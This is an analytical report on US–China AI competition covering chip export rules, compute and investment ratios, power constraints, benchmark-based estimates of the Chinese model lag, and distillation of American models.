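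Three days later the bureau released its rule on remote access. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS is still responsible for enforcing the rule, and the reports about Megaspeed give some reason to doubt how keenly it will enforce it.

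Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the terms. The rule took effect on 19 November and has three main parts:

- Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.
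- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with American headquarters.
- Foreign chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they are making for an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold is about 750 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Chinese companies could rent smaller amounts at many separate sites, which might be enough for inference, but the rule counts linked data centres as one.

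Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Nobody yet knows how many licences the government will grant. The rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January.

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, hours after Trump called for his return. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). The same day, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

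Huang has since denied, in a written statement to Congress, that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). But in an 11-hour interview with House investigators on 1 December, he acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up there (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

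Legislation would be harder to reverse than a rule. The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, in January 2025. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in the November rule. The House's remote-access bill would put part of the new policy into law, and Speaker Mike Johnson has also backed legislation to tighten controls on chip exports. Even if the House bill lapses in January, the Megaspeed hearings suggest that both parties want tighter controls.

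### What losing rented chips would do

Pilz and Khan's ratio of 8.1 by user makes it easy to estimate what the November rule could do. Set China's compute at 1 and America's at 8.1. If about a third of China's compute is rented, as ChinaTalk's count implies, then losing all of it would leave China with two-thirds of a unit:

8.1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 12.15

The ratio would rise from about eight to about 12 without anyone making or moving a chip. If American companies rented the chips instead, it would be closer to 12.6. If the government licensed half of the existing rentals, the ratio would be 9.7.

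The rented share is the least certain input in this calculation. ChinaTalk estimates rented chips at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.8 million inside China, so the share could be from a quarter to a half. A complete cut-off of rentals would then produce a ratio between 10.8 and 16.2.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

The rented-chip calculation holds everything else constant. Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy and policy, published projections on 2 December that also account for new chips on both sides. The projections compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including rented compute.

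In Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent compute from the large American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium Group runs each scenario with both weak and strong growth in Chinese chip production.

| Scenario | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030, weak Chinese production | Ratio in 2030, strong Chinese production |
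|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 (peak) | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group's summary gives no figures for 2028, but assuming that each ratio changes by the same percentage every year from 2027 to 2030 gives a rough estimate. In the transactional scenario, the 2028 ratio would be 6.3 with weak Chinese production and 5.3 with strong production. In the strict scenario, it would be 13.5 with weak production and 9 with strong production.

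On these estimates, policy affects the compute ratio through the end of 2028 more than Chinese production does. The difference between strict and transactional policy changes the ratio by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2, while the difference between strong and weak production changes it by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. The true effect of production is probably even smaller, because new factories and memory lines take years to build up and most of their output would come late in the period.

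After 2028, Chinese production becomes about as important as policy. Rhodium Group calls production the dominant variable late in the strict scenario, where the ratio is 17 if production is weak and 5 if it is strong. Policy makes just as large a difference if production stays weak, with a ratio of 17 under strict controls and 5 under looser ones. The two variables are not fully independent, because strict controls on memory and chipmaking equipment also affect how fast production can grow.

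Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because technology executives' influence in the White House rises and falls and the administration fears Chinese retaliation. That would probably leave the ratio near today's eight at the end of 2028, with a reasonable range of 5 to 14. Bessent's forecast for 2028 implies a ratio of 5.3, near the bottom of that range. If he was counting in a similar way, his forecast is consistent with his department's rule largely failing.

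### If Taiwan's factories stopped

All these projections assume that TSMC keeps shipping chips. Lawfare notes that virtually all the most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that fighting around the island would endanger America's AI industry.

It is unclear whether a conflict would hurt China or the United States more. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a shock to Taiwan and a broader break in trade. This method measures an economy's dependence on all kinds of chips, including those in cars and factory equipment.

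In AI chips alone, the United States may have more to lose than China from a war over Taiwan. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a shooting war would destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry and cut everyone off from it, while Chinese factories would be hard to stop without bombing them. Its author doubts that China could rebuild TSMC's capabilities after an invasion, because much of the company's advantage is its engineers' knowledge. Export controls may also make a war more likely. China's need for Taiwan's chip industry is supposed to deter an attack, but Lawfare points out that China has less to protect as Washington cuts off its access.

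Even so, a war would probably not erase the American lead in compute by the end of 2028, because installed chips would keep running. Suppose the United States has 30 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China has 3.75 million, a third of them rented. If a war immediately ended the rentals and all supply from Taiwan, the ratio would jump from 8 to 12. If Huawei then kept adding 880,000 H100-equivalents a year and the United States added none, the ratio would fall to about 9 after one year and 7 after two. Huawei might not manage even that, since its 2026 output depends heavily on foreign memory. The war would change the growth of American compute more than the ratio. That growth would almost stop, because data centres already under construction would lack chips.

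## Whether US investment and electricity supply can keep growing

Even if Taiwan's factories keep running, American compute could stop growing for lack of money or electricity. In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four largest American spenders invested more than their businesses brought in.

### What the investment figures count

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives the widest gap between the two countries. It puts private AI investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times as much. These figures cover private investors' money going into AI companies. They exclude Chinese state funds and much of what large companies spend from their own revenue, including on the data centres that Google and Alibaba build for themselves.

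The Chinese figure is also out of date. Rhodium Group counted 282 billion yuan ($42 billion) of equity investment in Chinese AI between January and late August 2026, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). State funds and related bodies supplied about a quarter of direct investment in the industry. In chips and servers, state-backed investors and mostly state-owned banks supplied over 60 percent.

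Capital spending (capex) is a better guide to compute because it covers buildings, servers and chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent spent 131.9 billion yuan, or about $20 billion, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). The US companies spent nearly 11 times as much, but this leaves out ByteDance, which planned to spend up to $70 billion in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Adding a quarter of that to the Chinese total brings the ratio below six.

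Capex can also come before chips are delivered. Tencent paid out about 59.3 billion yuan in the second quarter, including 51.4 billion in prepayments for computing power, according to NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2*.

The credit rating agency Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027. It expects the six largest American cloud companies to spend over $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027, Caixin Global (2026) reported.

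| Measure | United States ($ billion) | China ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 (Stanford) | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 |
| Capex, third quarter of 2026 (four US companies; Alibaba and Tencent) | 210 | 20 | 11 |
| AI infrastructure and data centres, 2026 (Rhodium Group) | 800 | 139 | 5.8 |
| Capex, 2026 (Moody's) | 785 | 140 | 5.6 |
| Capex, 2027 (Moody's) | 1,000 | 165 | 6.1 |

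Chinese spending has been catching up. Rhodium Group estimated that American companies invested about ten times as much as Chinese ones in data centres in 2025, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. A spending ratio of 5.8 can still mean a larger gap in compute, because Chinese companies pay more for chips. If they pay 60 percent more, as the AI Futures Project estimated, the compute ratio would be 9.3. Construction is cheaper in China, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

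Beijing's plans would not close the gap. A reported five-year data-centre programme, using at least 80 percent domestic chips, would cost 2 trillion yuan, or 400 billion a year. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) calls the total "peanuts". The yearly amount is less than half of the 932 billion yuan that Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest in 2026.

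Chinese companies may also struggle to find enough chips to buy. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 53 percent in the third quarter, but that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects growth of only 30 to 45 percent next year. Wu blamed the new American rules and said Alibaba might cut its target of 20 gigawatts (GW) of data centres. The company's own new chip does not enter mass production until early 2027. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Wu still expects Alibaba's heaviest investment to come in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

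### Forecasts of American spending have been too low

Analysts have underestimated American capex three years in a row. Goldman Sachs, in *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), found that the consensus forecast at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20 percent. Actual growth exceeded 50 percent in both years, so spending was at least 25 percent above forecast (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

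The error for 2026 looks larger. In December 2025, the consensus forecast was that the big cloud companies would spend $527 billion in 2026. Early in 2026, LPL's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* reported that five of them were expected to spend more than $600 billion. By October, just four of those five expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, at least 37 percent more than the December consensus.

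The companies also underestimated their own spending. Fitzgerald put the four companies' combined guidance for 2026 at over $640 billion in January and $720 billion to $745 billion in July. The top of the range fell slightly in October, and actual spending could still come in lower. Google has to spend at least 23 percent more in the fourth quarter than in the third to meet its guidance, and Meta at least 41 percent more.

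The annual estimates all erred in the same direction, but they come from a single boom, so they are not independent tests. A forecaster who therefore adds a third to every estimate will be badly wrong when the boom slows. Some of the extra spending also went to higher prices rather than more compute. Amazon cited the rising cost of memory when it raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to eMarketer's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*.

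The companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027. Amazon, for example, has said only "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, which would be growth of about 37 percent, less than half the rate in the latest quarter.

### How long the leading developers can outgrow everyone else

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and their share of the world's supply has been growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world total was growing threefold.

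A developer can outgrow the total only until it holds most of it. If the pair's compute grows fourfold a year and the world's threefold, their share after t years is:

share = starting share × (4/3)^t

A starting share of 20 percent doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent after five. By the end of 2028, three years after the start, the pair would have between 36 and 47 percent, which still leaves some room to grow.

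OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow the world's total compute for as long if that total grows more slowly, and 2027 spending plans suggest that it will. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If spending grows by 37 percent in 2027, the world will add about 1.8 times as much compute that year as in 2026 (1.37 × 1.3), compared with 2.7 times as much in 2025 as in 2024. At that pace, total compute would roughly double each year instead of tripling. If it tripled in 2026 and then doubled in both 2027 and 2028, fourfold annual growth would give OpenAI and Anthropic between 80 and 107 percent of the world's compute by the end of 2028. They can't get that much, because Google, Meta and many others need chips too.

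The fastest growth in frontier developers' compute will probably end during 2027 or 2028. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as total compute. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capex to more than double every year, which it thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It still expects progress to continue, since chips would keep improving and developers could train new models on the compute they had. But the leading American developers would lose one way of pulling ahead of Chinese developers.

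### What the models earn

Revenue helps determine how long investors will pay for this growth. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* gives the annualised figures behind that finding. Anthropic earned about $65 billion and OpenAI $40 billion. ByteDance earned about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover access to their models and exclude advertising and other income that AI helps produce.

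Low prices explain part of the gap. Rhodium Group estimates that most leading Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 per task, while Anthropic's top models cost $2 to $4.

Open weights also make it hard to charge more. On 26 August Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and began selling access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A day later, 12 other companies were selling access to it too. By mid-September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai, and Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter had fallen from 88 to 22 percent. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

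US AI companies' revenue has grown extremely fast. Epoch AI's You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. In October, Blodget (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that Anthropic had barely grown between July and September. By late November, according to Parekh, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $70 billion. Their combined revenue had risen 44 percent in about three months, so the pause at Anthropic was not a general fall in demand.

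### Where the money could run short

Free cash flow, the cash a company has left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year at the four big American companies, by Fitzgerald's count. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The companies are borrowing to fill the gap. Rhodium Group put net debt financing by five large American companies at $163 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025, 鞭牛士Bianews reports.

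Shareholders have become less patient. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell almost 13 percent in one day in October, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The fall reflected worries about its search business as well as its capital spending.

The largest companies still seem unlikely to stop investing suddenly. Moody's thinks that American and Chinese companies have enough cash to absorb 12 to 24 months of heavy spending without serious damage to their credit. That would cover most of the period to the end of 2028. The six American companies have also signed about $1.2 trillion of data-centre leases, including over $820 billion for leases that have not started. These contracts make it hard to cut spending quickly, though they would also make a slump more painful.

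Smaller companies are more exposed. CoreWeave and its rivals borrowed tens of billions of dollars to buy chips and rent them out, and Blodget reported in October that their shares were collapsing as interest rates rose. By Parekh's figures, OpenAI has promised to buy roughly $750 billion of compute and Anthropic roughly $895 billion, in each case about 11 times the company's annual revenue. The two companies can pay for this only if their revenue keeps growing or investors keep lending. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

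Chinese companies face the same financial pressure. Tencent and Alibaba together had negative free cash flow of 103.6 billion yuan in the third quarter, and Alibaba sold $10 billion of new shares in August. Chinese developers rely more on equity than US developers do, and their valuations are higher relative to revenue. Rhodium Group put DeepSeek's valuation at 163 times its annual revenue and Moonshot's at 50 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. A worldwide fall in AI shares could therefore hurt Chinese developers at least as badly as US ones, unless the state intervened.

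### Whether electricity has held back American sites

China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, while the United States added about 49 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which usually produce well below their maximum output, and most of the power goes to uses other than AI.

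The United States leads China in data centre capacity, however. According to Caixin Global, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the United States had 52 GW at the end of 2025 and China had 28 GW, and expects them to have 100 GW and 67 GW by 2030. At the steady growth rates these figures imply, the United States would add about 25 GW by the end of 2028 and China about 19 GW.

American developers are planning on more than that. OpenAI expected its capacity to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, as Epoch AI supposes, OpenAI alone would need about 10 GW more in two years, while the IEA forecasts an increase of about 16 GW for all American data centres. OpenAI can build abroad or take over capacity that others use now, as Anthropic did when it rented a whole data centre from xAI. Otherwise, the IEA's forecast is too low or OpenAI's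 is too high.

A large new data centre may have to wait for the local utility to build lines and substations before it can connect. It may also have to wait for new power plants, which must queue for their own grid connections. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that plants completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from their first connection request.

Developers can avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually from gas. But GE Vernova, one of the main makers of large gas turbines, said in December 2025 that it expected to be sold out through 2028. Most large turbines ordered now will therefore arrive after the period this forecast covers. On-site plants also need air-pollution permits, which give opponents a chance to object. By March 2025 local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data-centre projects, according to Data Center Watch, a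 group that tracks such opposition.

There is direct evidence that a lack of power has delayed some American compute. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in autumn 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. The evidence from 2026 is less clear. In October Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion and blamed outside companies for delivering capacity late. Its finance chief, quoted by Chittum, did not say whether a lack of power had caused the delays.

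Microsoft's $5 billion cut was 3 percent of its budget, and it came in a quarter of record spending by the four companies. So far, power shortages seem to have delayed particular sites without stopping overall growth. They could matter more in 2028, once companies have used up the easiest grid connections. In China, chips are still a tighter limit than electricity.

### How far American spending would have to fall

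A simple model shows how a slump would affect the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute at the end of 2026 and the United States has 8. If American compute tripled in 2026, about 5.3 of those 8 units are new. Suppose a dollar buys 30 percent more compute each year. If American spending stays at its 2026 level, the United States adds 6.9 units in 2027 and 9 in 2028, for a total of about 24 by the end of 2028.

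| US spending in 2027 and 2028 | US compute at the end of 2028 | Ratio if Chinese compute doubles | Ratio if Chinese compute quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 37 percent a year | 34 | 17 | 9 |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Falls to half the 2026 level | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Stops completely | 8 | 4 | 2 |

If Chinese compute only doubles, the ratio would still be eight at the end of 2028 even with American spending cut in half from January 2027 onward. If Chinese compute quadruples, the ratio drops to six as soon as American spending stops growing. Growth closer to doubling seems more likely if the November rule holds. Even before the rule, Moody's expected Chinese capex to rise by only 18 percent in 2027.

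A later slump would have less effect because chips already installed would keep running. If American spending grew as planned in 2027 and then stopped completely, the United States would still have 17.5 units of compute at the end of 2028. That would be about nine times China's compute if China's had doubled by then, and about four times if it had quadrupled.

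## Whether more compute produces a lasting lead in models

American companies have about eight times as much compute as Chinese ones, and the ratio for the top developers may be about ten. By simple arithmetic, a tenfold lead should put American models about two years ahead, but Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Some of the reasons the lag is shorter than expected depend on what the US government and American labs do, so they could disappear by 2028.

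### How analysts measure the lag

Measuring the model lag requires a common scale for American and Chinese models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of tests into one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. It can therefore compare models that haven't all taken the same tests, and hard tests distinguish between strong models better than easy ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

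By this measure, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The result covers models released through December 2025.

The lag changes a lot between releases. On 25 July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 reasoning model that scored 145.3. Google had reached 144.6 on 31 March and OpenAI 147 on 16 April, so Alibaba was between three and four months behind. Chinese flagship models released between September and December scored about the same or slightly lower, so by the start of December the lag had grown to about eight months.

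The scores are also uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of about three points either way for the Qwen3 model. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so three points is nearly three months of progress. A difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag is therefore within the margin of error.

A month of lag also represents a larger gap in capability than it once did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the frontier rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. If the lag stays at seven months while the pace of progress doubles, the capability gap doubles too.

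In its newest comparison, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable guide to the Chinese lag in 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points would be seven months of progress, so the four-month and eight-point figures are consistent only if the frontier has recently been rising faster than that.

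### Why Stanford's gap looks so small

Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers to their question from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Blockport's *China Narrows AI Lead Over U.S. to 39 Arena Points* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena score 39 points higher than ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0.

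The percentage gap means very little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. It divides 39 points by a score of about 1,450, so adding 1,000 to every score would reduce it to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. A 39-point lead means voters would prefer the leader about 56 percent of the time, calculated as 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), and this is the meaningful measure of the gap.

Epoch AI notes that Arena voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini about 56 percent of the time. On the ECI, the two models are almost six points apart, or about five months of progress. So a small preference on Arena is compatible with a lag of several months. Most people ask questions that both models can answer well, so style and tone influence the vote. A capability index gives more weight to problems that only the stronger model can solve.

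Other percentages have the same weakness, since a percentage gap shrinks on any test that both countries' models have nearly mastered. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent.

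### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, also uses item response theory. Its formula for the chance that model i solves task j is:

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93 percent chance.

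DeepSeek's own results made V4 look only two months behind. The difference came mostly from tests that DeepSeek did not report. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of a model released four months earlier, in February. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6.

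CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls, so an outside estimate is useful. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

In July, Kimi K3 convinced some analysts that China no longer lagged the US. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), showed that the size of the gap depended heavily on the index used. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on an index from the testing company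 Artificial Analysis, but four to five months behind based on an unofficial calculation of the model's ECI score, 155.5.

Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, which are Kimi K3's strengths. The model did worse at research mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. It was also weak at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, pointed out that Kimi K3's unofficial ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

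| Source | What it compared | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 (4 in cyber) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, unofficial ECI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
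| Freedom Frequency | Best models, November 2026 | 6 to 9 |

The November estimate is higher, probably because American labs have released stronger models since July. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. DeepSeek's researchers gave the same figure for the lag without distillation, so the two estimates may not be independent. A lag of about seven months is a fair estimate for released models at the end of 2026.

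All of these are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago an American model was as good as today's best Chinese one. A forward-looking lag forecasts how long China will take to match today's best American model. Using trend lines, scaling01 forecasts that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a 90 percent interval of about nine to 14 months.

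### Why a tenfold ratio has not meant a two-year lag

Suppose both sides' compute grows by a factor of g each year and the leader has R times as much as the follower. The follower then has as much as the leader had some time ago:

delay in years = ln R / ln g

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has been tripling each year and that OpenAI's has been quadrupling. With R = 10, the delay is ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years (25 months) if compute triples each year, and 20 months if it quadruples. The observed lag is about a third as long.

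This formula assumes that Chinese developers' algorithms are as far behind as their compute. If they learned each new algorithm immediately, the fast-follower formula would apply instead. That formula uses an illustrative threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, so the yearly factor is 3 × 3 = 9 and the lag is ln 10 / ln 9 years, or about 13 months.

Ideas spread quickly. When OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, some using much less compute. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months. But Epoch AI doubts that copying alone could offset a tenfold gap in compute. The follower still has to work out the details and complete a training run of perhaps three months, while the leader keeps advancing.

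The ratio of ten may be too high, because no single American lab controls all the American compute. Parrack estimated a ratio of 3.5 between a leading American lab and a leading Chinese one. American labs also spend a lot of compute on serving customers. Chinese labs face that problem too. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because it was short of compute.

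More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used over seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored about three points lower. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came within three points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the training compute.

Distillation is the other large factor. Epoch AI thinks it might reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. Taking that as a factor of three, the formula gives the following lags:

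| Assumption | Effective ratio | Yearly factor | Predicted lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 10 | 3 | 25 |
| New algorithms spread at once | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| Algorithms spread at once, plus distillation | 3.3 | 9 | 7 |
| Algorithms spread at once, comparing single labs | 3.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Algorithms spread at once, comparing single labs, plus distillation | 1.2 | 9 | 1 |

Together, the explanations predict too short a lag, so at least one must have a smaller effect than assumed in the table. Algorithms probably spread more slowly than that. They account for half of the yearly growth in this example, so each month's delay in copying them adds half a month to the lag. If copying takes ten months (seven to reproduce a method and three to train with it), the predicted lag in the last row rises from one month to six, close to what testers observe.

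Other combinations would fit just as well, so we can't infer from the size of the lag how much each factor contributes. But the fit does show that a seven-month lag is compatible with compute being very important.

### Test tuning and hidden models

The true lag may be longer than measured, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. The PortBench results suggest that DeepSeek and Z.ai did so more than their American rivals. Moonshot published 35 test results for Kimi K3, but none covered cyber skills or very long texts, and few covered mathematics. On CAISI's private tests, which reduce this problem, the lags were still only six to eight months.

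American labs also use their best models before outsiders can test them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, about three and a half months before the public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, in early June. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, has said the gap "may in fact be widening" for this reason. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, though they seem to hold them back for less time. A seven-month lag between released models could therefore be a lag of nine or ten months between the best models, released or not.

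### Distillation and the attempt to stop it

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found that distillation methods were becoming more sophisticated. For example, a developer can use the stronger model to grade answers from the developer's own model.

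Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. The size of the student model matters more. After distillation from R1, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72 percent. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34 percent.

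Some researchers think this evidence makes distillation look more important than it is. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese labs mostly use answers from American models to prepare their own models for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks with checkable answers and learns from its successes. The essay also argues that Chinese experts could write the preparatory data, though this would be slower and cost more. If so, blocking distillation would delay Chinese labs without stopping them.

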